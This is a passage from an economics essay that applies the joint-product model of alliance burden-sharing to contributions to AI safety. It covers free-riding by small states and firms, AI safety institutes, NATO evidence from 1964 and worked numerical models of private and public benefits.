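# The joint-product model of burden-sharing applied to AI safety contributions

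## Contributions to AI safety and the problem of who pays

The joint-product model comes from the economics of military alliances, where it helps explain why members carry unequal shares of a common cost. In the model, one contribution produces both a public benefit that reaches every member and a private benefit that only the contributor enjoys. For example, a country that buys patrol ships helps deter its allies' enemies and can also use the ships to police its own fishing grounds. Economists developed the model in response to an older theory, which Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser based on NATO in 1966. That theory predicts that small members will contribute little and leave most of the cost to large ones.

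Some small states and small firms contribute to AI safety, which covers measures against accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Under the older theory, they would be expected to leave this work to the United States, China and the biggest companies, because everyone benefits from preventing AI catastrophes, whoever pays for it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a British government account of a July meeting of state AI testers in Seoul, lists new papers from Singapore, Canada and France on unsolved problems in testing. Cohere, a Canadian AI company far smaller than OpenAI, has signed an agreement to work with Canada's safety institute on research and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

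This does not prove that small actors pay more than their share. A good guide to testing may cost only a few salaries, but the older theory leaves it unclear why small actors would pay even that.

### Public goods, free-riding and spill-ins

Nobody can exclude others from a pure public good, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose five households live on an unlit lane. A street lamp costs 100, and each household would pay up to 40 to have light. Together they value the lamp at 200, but no household will buy it alone. Each does best if it can free-ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. If the owner of the biggest house instead values the light at 120, that owner buys the lamp and the other four households get the light for free. The public benefit that an actor gets from others' contributions is called its spill-in. If the total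 is the sum of all contributions, an actor who gives *q* towards a total of *Q* has a spill-in of *Q* − *q*.

Singapore's paper from the Seoul list works much like the lamp. It explains how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it, including how to build a realistic test environment, choose metrics, and combine automatic and human grading. A tester in Nairobi can follow the advice without paying Singapore, and doing so does not stop a tester in Ottawa from following it too. The paper is a spill-in for Kenya and Canada, which now have less reason to write their own. The world does not need three versions of the same guide, so this becomes a problem only when every country waits for another to write it.

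Firms face the problem too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an AI counterpart to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which one company's disaster could make the public lose trust in all of them and bring on a new "AI winter", a long collapse of investment. Each company therefore benefits from its rivals' caution, and a purely self-interested one will spend too little on its own precautions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same pattern in preparations for incidents that prevention fails to stop. Too few prepare, because the benefits spread widely while the costs fall on whoever prepares.

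### What contributors give and what they can keep back

Published safety research is the most open kind of contribution. The owner of a paper on detecting deception in AI models can withhold it only until it is published. There is sometimes good reason to do so, because safety research can also help people build more dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses that risk for each area of research and identifies verification mechanisms and shared protocols as suitable for cooperation between rivals. States and firms can also contribute money. The UK's Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as intended, reached over £27 million with funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

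Model testing is more mixed, because a single test produces several things. The tester can publish the method and the score, but may need to withhold dangerous details. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers to document their methods, the exact system they tested and their margins of error, but to hold back anything that would enable misuse or spoil the test for later use. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...?*, likewise sorts what the British and American institutes know into information to share, information to keep and information to decide on case by case. Some of the benefit stays with the tester whatever it publishes, because staff who examine a model before its release learn things that outsiders cannot, and their government can act on them early.

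The owner of a safety tool, such as software for testing or monitoring, decides who can use it. A company can publish the tool, keep it in-house, or share it with a few others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information-sharing and pooled resources among the leading AI companies, and the risk that antitrust law will deter such collaboration. These arrangements produce what economists call a club good, meaning that one member's use takes nothing from another's but the members can exclude outsiders.

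Standards work produces guidance that anyone can use. For example, NIST, the American standards agency, announced a list of agreed testing practices in its notice *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Anybody may adopt these practices, but only the drafters had the chance to steer the text towards methods they already use.

Unlike other contributions, holding back a release consists of not doing something. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, while the firm bears the cost in lost sales, which appear in no safety budget. AI Impacts (2016) took the term for such goods, "mutual restraint", from the economist Scott Barrett, whose examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons. In Barrett's scheme, these goods need no cost-sharing but are hard to enforce. AI Impacts applied the term to states refraining from seizing the gains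 of superintelligence for themselves, but a delayed release also fits the category.

How much a firm's restraint adds to safety also depends on who else holds back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the frontier of AI development so that safety work can catch up. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race). The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities, and danger grows as it pulls ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. A pause by the trailing firm therefore does not affect the frontier, because the leader sets it. A small company well behind the leaders could give up a lot of revenue and add almost nothing to the common safety. Not every form of restraint is so all-or-nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos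 model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. This gave the public safer software and the selected organisations a head start.

### How far the public-good label fits

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of the label. The sixteen-author paper, whose contributors include the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a research agenda but no particular policy.

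The public-good label fits AI safety best as an explanation of why there is too little safety work. A company pays the full cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, because the measure also protects other companies and countries. States are likewise tempted to wait for each other, and they also worry that a rival will spend its money on offensive capabilities instead. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that "AI safety" covers goods with different aggregation rules, meaning that separate contributions combine into the total in different ways. Common standards for assessing safety need many contributors whose efforts add up. A breakthrough in proving software correct needs only one success, which everybody can then copy. Basic oversight is only as good as its weakest point, because unsafe development anywhere can harm people everywhere. A small country's effort may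 therefore be unnecessary in the search for a breakthrough but essential to basic oversight.

The label "public good" fits less well when applied to what goes into AI safety. Computing power, money and skilled staff are scarce, and what one laboratory uses is unavailable to others. The tools for making AI safe may be secret or patented even where the resulting safety is a public good. Safety work can also advance capabilities, which the paper calls the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better interpretability, the ability to see how a model reaches its outputs, helps overseers and may also help engineers build a stronger model. Incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and filters for harmful content are fairly easy to separate from capability work, but alignment research and improvements in reliability are not. This overlap gives states a reason to hoard safety advances and gives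 firms room for "safety-washing", or presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

Blomquist and colleagues also have a political worry that if safety is everybody's responsibility, the handful of companies and states that create most of the risk may feel less responsible. Companies that expect to have to share their advances may also invest less in them.

The paper treats the parts of a contribution that the contributor can keep mostly as obstacles to sharing, which is reasonable if the aim is to spread safety as widely as possible. In the joint-product model, however, these parts could be the private benefit of contributing. They include a skilled team, early knowledge of a model, or a method that also improves the product. This overlap between safety and private benefit makes contributions harder to count, since a firm's reliability research may be safety work, product development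 or both.

### AI safety institutes and their network

Much of what states contribute passes through AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, the UK's institute began as a taskforce in 2023, and the United States and Japan followed in February 2024. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading systems before their release, does its own research and gives grants. Singapore built its institute on an existing centre for digital trust. Unlike institutes that mainly research and advise, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act. CFG attributed the spread of institutes partly to each country's wish to shape international AI governance according to its own vision, which hints at a private benefit to the contributing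 state.

In November 2024 these bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. By July 2026 they had completed their first joint guidance document, for independent testers. China is not a member, so the group that shares this work is much smaller than the group that benefits from it.

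### Burden, overcontribution and the meaning of "small"

An actor's burden is its contribution divided by its size, which allows comparison between actors of different sizes. For example, it could be safety spending as a share of GDP for a state or of revenue for a firm. An actor overcontributes if it carries a larger burden than bigger actors do. If a country with a GDP of 500 spends 1 on AI safety and a country with a GDP of 20,000 spends 20, the large country spends twenty times as much, but the small one has twice the burden and overcontributes. Both countries, including the one that overcontributes, may still spend far less than would be best for the group.

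The result can depend entirely on how size is measured. Britain is one of the world's larger economies by GDP. But Leicht observes in *The Awareness Gap* that the US and China hold far more computing power and talent than anyone else, and on that measure Britain, France and Japan are small actors, as is Singapore. If a country has a tenth of US GDP and a fiftieth of US computing power, and spends a twentieth of what the US spends on safety, its burden is half the American one relative to GDP but two and a half times the American one relative to computing power.

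Each yardstick suits a different question. GDP and revenue show what an actor could afford. Computing power better reflects its share in creating the risk, and the size of its AI industry gives some indication of how much business it could win or lose. Alliance research mostly compares defence spending with GDP, so using GDP for states and revenue for firms allows the closest comparison with NATO, and anyone who claims overcontribution on another yardstick has to name it. It is also hard to decide whose contributions to count. A government institute's budget excludes safety research by the country's companies, which is a very large omission for the US.

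### From alliances to AI

No published work appears to formally apply the joint-product model to AI safety. Applying it there extends alliance theory, and findings about NATO support that extension only by analogy.

Some recent models come close to the joint-product model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability, but only by revealing its own progress to a competitor. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though they spur the competitor on. Outside rewards can undo that result. The subsidy that minimises accident risk is above zero only when the laboratory's own stake in avoiding the accident is small enough, and even then it has an upper limit. Extra private benefits can therefore increase contributions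 without making anyone safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a supply chain in which businesses that build on another company's model bear the costs of its safety failures. These businesses either improve the model themselves or pay the provider to do it. The paper assumes that the provider faces no liability and no direct loss of reputation, so its only reason to invest is its customers' money.

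The most closely related work is *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which treats benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, as public goods. Regulators, researchers and corporate buyers all rely on a good benchmark, but its maker captures only a fraction α of that value. The maker therefore invests too little, and the shortfall worsens as AI improves and the test questions have to become harder. The joint-product model instead treats the private return as a benefit separate from the public value, and this benefit can be larger, relative to the contributor's size, for a small contributor than for a large one.

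## The case that small actors will leave AI safety to large ones

In the mid-1960s the United States spent a larger share of its national product on defence than any of its NATO allies, even though the European members were much closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that he and Olson, then young economists at the RAND Corporation, were assigned to find an argument that would convince the allies to pay more. Their superiors did not like the result. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that the small allies served their own interests by paying less, and that appeals to fairness would not change this.

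### How allies divide the cost

Each ally in the model takes the others' spending as given and buys more defence as long as the next unit is worth at least as much to that ally as it costs. It ignores what the unit is worth to the other allies, so the alliance as a whole buys too little.

An ally also spends less on defence when the others spend more, because free defence works like extra income. Suppose a country's allies provide forces that would have cost it $10 billion, and the country puts a tenth of any additional income into defence. It now wants $1 billion more defence in total, but it has received $10 billion free, so it cuts its own spending by $9 billion. The other allies respond to its spending in the same way. The alliance settles where no member wants to change its contribution, given what the others contribute.

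Olson and Zeckhauser showed who ends up paying by imagining two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same price for defence but value it differently. They used curves, but the example also works with simple numbers. Suppose a unit of defence costs 1 and, when the two countries have *Q* units between them, one more is worth 100/*Q* to Big Atlantis and 10/*Q* to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units and Little Atlantis 10. If they form an alliance and keep both forces, they have 110 units, and the next one is worth 0.91 to Big Atlantis and 0.09 to Little Atlantis. Both values are below the price of 1, so both countries cut back. Big Atlantis stops when the total falls to 100. A unit is then worth only 0.1 to Little Atlantis, which keeps cutting until it supplies nothing.

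The total is also too low. At 100 units, one more would cost 1 and be worth 1.1 to the two countries together, so they would do best with 110. Ten equal countries would fall much further short. If each valued the next unit at 11/*Q*, the best total would still be 110, but they would buy only 11 units between them. A dominant member therefore makes the burden more unequal but brings the total much closer to the best level for the group.

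Little Atlantis gives nothing only because the example ignores income effects, which make a country less willing to give up more for defence as its sacrifice grows. With income effects, the small ally may contribute something, but still less than its proportional share. To show why, Olson and Zeckhauser supposed that Big Atlantis had twice the population and twice the income of Little Atlantis, with identical tastes and incomes per person, and that it spent twice as much on defence. Both countries enjoy the same total protection, and the next unit costs the same in both, but it protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis and so is worth twice as much there. Big Atlantis will therefore want to buy more, or Little Atlantis less, and the proportional split cannot last.

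### The assumptions and their exceptions

The basic model assumes that defence spending produces only a shared benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser knew this was not quite true, since Portugal's troops in Angola served a national aim. They accepted that such private benefits would make the burden less unequal.

The model also assumes that every ally pays the same constant price. In practice, conventional forces cost more per soldier as a country calls up more of its people, so a small country can get a fair amount of defence from the first few per cent of its income. This would keep small allies' spending above the very low level the model implies. But some weapons are cheaper to make in bulk, which favours large countries. Olson and Zeckhauser thought both effects were far too small to outweigh the differences in how much allies value defence.

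Contributions add up in the model, so a unit from Little Atlantis protects the alliance as well as a unit from Big Atlantis. The allies choose at the same time, and none of them holds back to make another pay. A large ally's threat to hold back would not be credible. If Big Atlantis disarmed, Little Atlantis would buy 10 units, and Big Atlantis would save 100 but lose defence that it values at about 230. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that bargaining usually favours the small ally, which has less to lose from a breakdown and more to gain from the other side's contribution.

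In the model, a "large" actor is one that places a high value on the shared good, and national income is only a proxy for that value. A country that borders the enemy, or dislikes it more strongly, may value defence more than a richer country far away does. If two allies have equal incomes, the one that values defence more spends more on it.

Small allies may pay their full share or more in two situations. The first is all-out war or extreme insecurity, when a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts into more defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew. The second is an agreement under which each member pays a fixed percentage of the cost of every additional unit, as NATO members did for shared infrastructure such as pipelines and depots.

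### The test on NATO in 1964

If the model is right, members with a larger national product should spend a larger percentage of it on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against the following figures for 14 NATO members.

| Member | National product, 1964 ($ billion) | Share spent on defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
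| France | 73.4 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.490. A correlation that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Figures for 1960 gave a stronger correlation of 0.635. The larger members tended to be richer, but the link held after adjusting for income per person.

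Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy in the table and the second-highest defence share. Zeckhauser attributes this to its colonies, which gave it a reason unrelated to NATO to keep an army. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73. The theory therefore fits the other members well, and the country it fits worst had an obvious private benefit from its army.

The result also depends on including the United States. Without it, the correlation drops to 0.36, which is too weak to rule out chance among 13 countries. Every member contributed something, and even Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent, so the data fit the milder version of the theory, with income effects, rather than the extreme one. A single year's figures cannot settle the matter, and economists have run many more tests since.

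Olson and Zeckhauser also looked at United Nations contributions and foreign aid. Among 97 UN members in 1961, those with larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or to exceed them by more, with a correlation of 0.404. For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.770 in one set of figures and 0.439 in another. With only 12 donors, the second result was not quite significant, and they left the question of foreign aid open. The UN result is perhaps more useful for AI, because a network of safety institutes is more like a voluntary international body than an army.

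### The same argument applied to AI

AI safety knowledge spreads even more freely than military protection. An army that has to cover another border may defend the old ones less well, whereas a testing guide like Singapore's stays just as useful when another country uses it. Blomquist and colleagues note that even advances patented at first usually end up shaping practice across the field. Exploratory research also has high fixed costs that come before there is anything to share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives this combination of spillovers and upfront costs as a reason to suspect that too little exploratory research is done. A small country can avoid those costs by waiting for a larger one to pay them.

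Small actors also have little direct influence over the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.5 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China. A few of these models underlie services in health care, finance and education around the world, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. A safer training method at one leading developer could therefore protect more people than anything a small state does with its own industry. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this kind of powerlessness might partly explain why neutralism appealed to small countries, whose sacrifices hardly affected the global balance.

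Large actors, by contrast, have more to lose, at least in total. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. A project that reduced the risk of a global AI catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point would therefore be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion to the United States and $6 billion to Singapore. If the project cost $50 billion, the United States should pay for it even if nobody else helped, but Singapore should not pay for it alone.

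Jones's model also has the feature that makes allies cut back when others spend. If *N* people each spend *x*, the risk of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Only the total, *Nx*, matters, and each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The more the United States spends, the less Singapore's next dollar achieves.

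Together, these points suggest that the large AI powers are what Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that great powers acting separately may also provoke each other into a race. The theory may also apply to restraint. Zeckhauser points out that when OPEC, the oil exporters' group, had to limit production to keep prices up, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts. By analogy, the leading AI companies would do most of the slowing down.

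### What the claim of underprovision supports

Many authors agree that the world spends too little on AI safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and proposes an international research project to which members would contribute jointly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also attributes the shortfall to free-riding. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure that worsens when harm is delayed or hard to trace, because companies then have even less reason to prevent the harm.

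Jones suggests how large the gap could be. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile for people alive today, even if they care nothing about future generations. The average across many simulated combinations of assumptions is above 8 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, using the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other policies. They estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. But Jones's model treats society as a single decision-maker, so it estimates what people should be willing to spend together, not what separate countries will spend when each can wait for the others.

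Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that the group will provide too little and that its small members will pay less than their share. All of this evidence supports only the first prediction, because it shows underfunding but not who is paying.

Some of the shortfall comes from racing rather than free-riding. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a company sure of being first would invest in safety as far as customers, regulators and courts rewarded it, and that competition can push investment below that level. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. They add that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others are not doing so. A free-rider does less when others do more, whereas a company in a race can do more without falling behind when its rivals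 are careful too. Where racing dominates, one actor's safety work can therefore encourage another's, and the central mechanism of the alliance model fails.

Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a firm gains when a competitor goes bankrupt, whereas a country usually loses when an ally falls. Their theory should therefore fit states that share a fear of AI accidents better than it fits companies that compete for the same customers.

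### Where AI differs from the alliance

The argument's weakest assumption is that large actors will act on what they have to lose. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded a 2023 order that had required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites this as an example of how political change can undo safety measures. Shulman and Thornley point to a more general problem, a version of the winner's curse. Other things being equal, the actors most likely to deploy a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger, so the leader in AI may be ahead partly because it worries less.

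The alliance model can accommodate this, but its prediction then changes. Suppose the government of Big Atlantis dismisses the threat and values the next unit of defence at only 5/*Q*. Little Atlantis, which values it at 10/*Q*, now buys 10 units and Big Atlantis buys none, so the total falls from 100 to 10. The small country overcontributes without any private benefit, and both countries are much less safe. Testing the theory on AI would require measuring how much each government fears the risk independently of what it spends. Otherwise, one could explain any pattern of spending afterwards by saying that the big spenders must have cared more.

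The largest companies may not have the most at stake either. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider of a model bargains with each business customer over the price of access and recovers only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may invest too little. The customers compete with each other and generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But a customer's additional training protects only its own product, so this is not a case of small firms supplying a public good. The paper covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, however much damage it does to others.

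Costs differ greatly between large and small actors. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and note that companies have internal systems more capable than those they release. Outside researchers often lack the computing power to study how such models are trained, and a small state cannot test a model it has no access to. Small actors are therefore more likely to contribute little, but for a different reason from the one in the theory. Little Atlantis could buy defence and chooses not to, whereas a small institute without access may be willing to contribute but unable to, and low spending alone does not show which reason applies.

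Better access to models would help distinguish free-riding from lack of access. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading companies to release small open versions of their models, so that independent researchers can develop safety methods that carry over to the large ones. If small actors responded with much more safety work, lack of access was holding them back, but if they did little, free-riding would be the better explanation.

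Contributions also don't simply add up. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that only a few experts can write test questions hard enough to distinguish the best models, and that ten thousand less skilled people cannot replace a hundred of them. A small country with the right specialists could therefore matter more than its budget suggests. For some kinds of safety work, the result may depend on the best effort or on the weakest one, in which case the alliance model does not apply in its original form.

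An AI power also has bargaining leverage that the United States largely lacked in NATO. Once the treaty was in force, the United States could hardly threaten to leave a small ally undefended. No comparable treaty obliges an AI power to give other countries access to its models, so it can withhold access from those that contribute nothing. But it cannot withhold the lower risk of a global catastrophe, so small actors can still free-ride on that part of the benefit.

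The wartime exception could also apply if governments came to see AI as an emergency. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. This shows how much a country will sacrifice when the danger is plain, but much of the benefit went to its own residents. Governments would have to increase spending on AI safety in the same way for a risk that is less visible and a benefit that is more widely shared.

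## The case that private benefits make small actors contribute more

Olson and Zeckhauser treated private benefits, such as Portugal's use of its army in Angola, as exceptions to their basic model. The joint-product model instead includes them in every member's calculation. Economists can then work out how large a private benefit must be before a small member carries the heavier burden.

### From a pure public good to a mixed one

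Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that, because of private benefits, suspicion among allies may leave an alliance with larger forces. A country that thinks it may one day fight its neighbour keeps a bigger army, and that army also deters the common enemy. The allies coordinate less well and waste some of the money, but they have more troops between them. They asked how much smaller the forces of NATO's minor members would be without their "private fears and quarrels", and warned the United States that too much unity with its partners might prove extremely expensive.

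Other economists then added private benefits to the theory. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, credit a 1967 study by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou and Sandler's *Impurity of Defense* (1977) with the idea that defence spending has several outputs, some of which allies share more fully than others. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence spending is an "impure" public good, because allies can divide up its benefits or exclude each other from them. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, later gave a general mathematical model that covers any purchase with both private and public effects, including gifts to charity.

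Weapons differ greatly in how far allies share their benefits. Sandler and Murdoch put nuclear deterrence closest to a pure public good, since a believable threat to retaliate can cover eighteen allies as well as fifteen. Conventional troops protect the places where they stand. The country that sends them can leave an ally out, and the same army is spread thinner over a longer border. Some spending helps only the country that pays, such as Britain's operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland, its forces in the Falklands, and the Greek and Turkish build-ups on Cyprus. No other ally's army would have supplied these benefits, so each country had to pay for them itself.

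Sandler and Murdoch describe the mix of benefits by the ratio of excludable benefits to total benefits. They expect the link between an ally's size and its burden to weaken as that ratio rises. A weaker link brings small allies closer to paying their proportional share, but it does not explain why they would pay more than that, as a theory of overcontribution must.

### What one more unit is worth to the contributor

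Suppose a unit of effort costs *p* and yields α units of private benefit and β units of public benefit. Let *m* be what one more unit of the private benefit is worth to the actor, and *M* what one more unit of the public benefit is worth to that same actor. The actor contributes until

α*m* + β*M* = *p*.

Cornes and Sandler derive this condition, in different notation, from ordinary consumer theory. The actor divides a fixed income between the joint product and other things and, as in the older model, takes everyone else's contributions as given. Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, use the same rule for defence and cite a 2001 article by Sandler and Keith Hartley as another source for it.

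For example, a patrol ship that costs 100 might give a country three units of fishery protection and two units of deterrence. If the country values each unit at 20, the ship is worth 60 for the fisheries and 40 for the deterrence. The total equals the cost, so the country buys this ship but no more. If the ship provided only deterrence, it would be worth 40, and the country would leave the purchase to its allies. When α is zero, the condition becomes the one in the older alliance model, and when β is zero, it describes an ordinary private purchase, such as a fishing boat.

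In this example, an ally's ship adds to the country's deterrence but does nothing for its fisheries. When the allies buy more ships, *M* falls and the country buys fewer, but never fewer than it would buy for its fisheries alone. The private benefit therefore sets a minimum contribution, whereas a small ally in the older model can contribute nothing.

### When one contribution encourages another

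Under some conditions, an actor gives more because others give more. In the older model, this can happen only through income effects, as in all-out war. Cornes and Sandler found that it can also happen through the private benefit.

Suppose the allies launch more ships, and the value of another unit of deterrence falls from 20 to 12.5. The country's next ship is now worth 60 plus 25, or 85, so it buys fewer. But suppose the allies' ships also report what they see, which helps the country's own patrols catch poachers. If a unit of fishery protection is now worth 27, the next ship is worth 81 plus 25, or 106, and the country buys more. The private and public benefits are then complements, meaning that more of one makes the actor value the other more. This effect must be strong to outweigh the usual temptation to cut back, and it counts for more when each unit of effort has a high private yield.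 We can't tell from theory alone which of the two is stronger.

NATO may have moved from one situation to the other. Under its early doctrine, it would answer any Soviet attack with American nuclear weapons, and the small allies could rely on these at little cost. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with measured force and escalate only if necessary. European tanks and American missiles now had to work together. According to Sandler and Murdoch, an ally that neglected its conventional forces became a weak link that might draw an attack. Cornes and Sandler expected that under the new doctrine allies would cut their own spending less when others spent more, or would even raise it, and they cite supporting evidence from nine allies.

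Researchers have also found evidence of matching outside defence. Kotchen and Wagner (2023), in *Crowding In with Impure Altruism*, report that each additional dollar of public funding for American national parks drew in 27 cents' worth of volunteering on average. If volunteers cared only about the state of the parks, more public money should have given them a reason to volunteer less. Kotchen and Wagner show that the result fits a model in which people value both the cause and their own act of giving. These volunteers were individuals, though, and a government may not get the same satisfaction from contributing.

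In AI safety, one country's contribution could lead others to contribute either less or more. A country that wants only general assurance about AI may read Singapore's testing guide and decide that it needs no testers of its own. Another country may want to know how a model behaves in its hospitals and in its own language, and it may hire more testers because the guide makes them more useful. The theory, applied here by analogy, suggests that countries are most likely to match each other's contributions where each needs answers that nobody else will produce.

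In Cornes and Sandler's model, two actors with identical incomes and tastes can also end up with one contributing most of the total and the other very little. This happens if one starts out expecting little from the other and so gives a lot, which confirms the other's expectation of a nearly free ride. It can happen even without private benefits, so an unequal burden doesn't prove that the actor carrying it gets more in return.

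### Why the total still falls short

Private benefits do not make an actor consider what its contribution is worth to others. Suppose the next patrol ship is worth 98 to a country and costs 100, so the country does not buy it. If the ship would also give nine allies deterrence worth 5 each, the group gives up 143 in benefits to save 100. Matching can reduce such losses, but each country still contributes only as much as is best for itself.

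Cornes and Sandler measure the shortfall by dividing what actors give by what would be best for the group, so a value of 1 means no shortfall. They call this an index of "easy riding", because most actors give something and few ride entirely free. With joint products, adding members can move the index in either direction. The one exception to the shortfall arises if people eventually have all the public good they want. A large enough group may then reach that level without coordination, and one more unit would benefit nobody. This might happen with a testing guide that is already good enough, but it is harder to imagine with protection from catastrophe, since a lower risk is nearly always worth something.

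Private benefits also change what happens when money moves between contributors. Cornes and Sandler discuss the economist Peter Warr's result that redistributing income among contributors to a pure public good leaves the total contribution unchanged. Those who gain money give more, those who lose it give less, and the changes cancel out. This no longer holds when contributing also brings a private benefit, and the total can rise if the money goes to those with a strong private motive. By analogy, a grant to a small AI safety institute could increase total effort even if the money came from a larger contributor's safety budget.

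Better cost-sharing rules could close the gap. Chan and Dinelli (2020), in *Optimal Cost Sharing for Green Goods*, design a scheme that achieves an efficient supply of mixed goods without outside revenue. Without an arrangement like this, small actors may carry a heavy burden while the group still does too little.

### From a lighter burden to a reversed one

Buchholz and Sandler prove that, among actors with equal incomes, those with larger private benefits contribute more. They describe this as a new kind of exploitation, in which actors with low private benefits free-ride on those with high ones. The proof assumes equal incomes, so it does not cover cases where the actor with the larger private benefit is also much smaller.

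They give examples in which the poorest actor contributes most. In one, three actors have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and the poorest has by far the strongest taste for the public good. The poorest gives 0.4, the middle one 0.2 and the richest nothing. Other differences can outweigh size if they are big enough, but here the poorest actor's taste parameter was six times the richest one's. The example also includes no private benefit, only a taste for the public good itself.

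A new example with invented numbers can show how private benefits interact with size. It estimates nothing about real states or companies. Take a large actor of size 10 and a small one of size 1. Each chooses its own contribution *q* to make the following as large as possible:

*s* ln *Q* + *v* ln *q* − *q*.

Here *s* is the actor's size, *Q* is the total contribution and *v* is the weight of the private benefit. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each additional unit worth less than the last. One more unit of the public good is worth *s*/*Q*, as in the Atlantis example but at a tenth of the scale. One more unit of the actor's own effort also brings a private benefit worth *v*/*q*. The actor stops contributing when *s*/*Q* + *v*/*q* = 1, which is the joint-product condition with α, β and the price all equal to 1.

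The weight *v* is the amount an actor would contribute, whatever the others did, if it cared only about its private benefit. The weight *s* is the total contribution it would want from all actors if it cared only about the public benefit. The table gives the results for four sets of private benefits.

| Private benefit | Large actor gives | Small actor gives | Large actor's burden | Small actor's burden |
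|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*v* = 0) | 10.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Proportional to size (*v* = 5 and 0.5) | 14.65 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Equal but low (*v* = 0.5 for both) | 9.98 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
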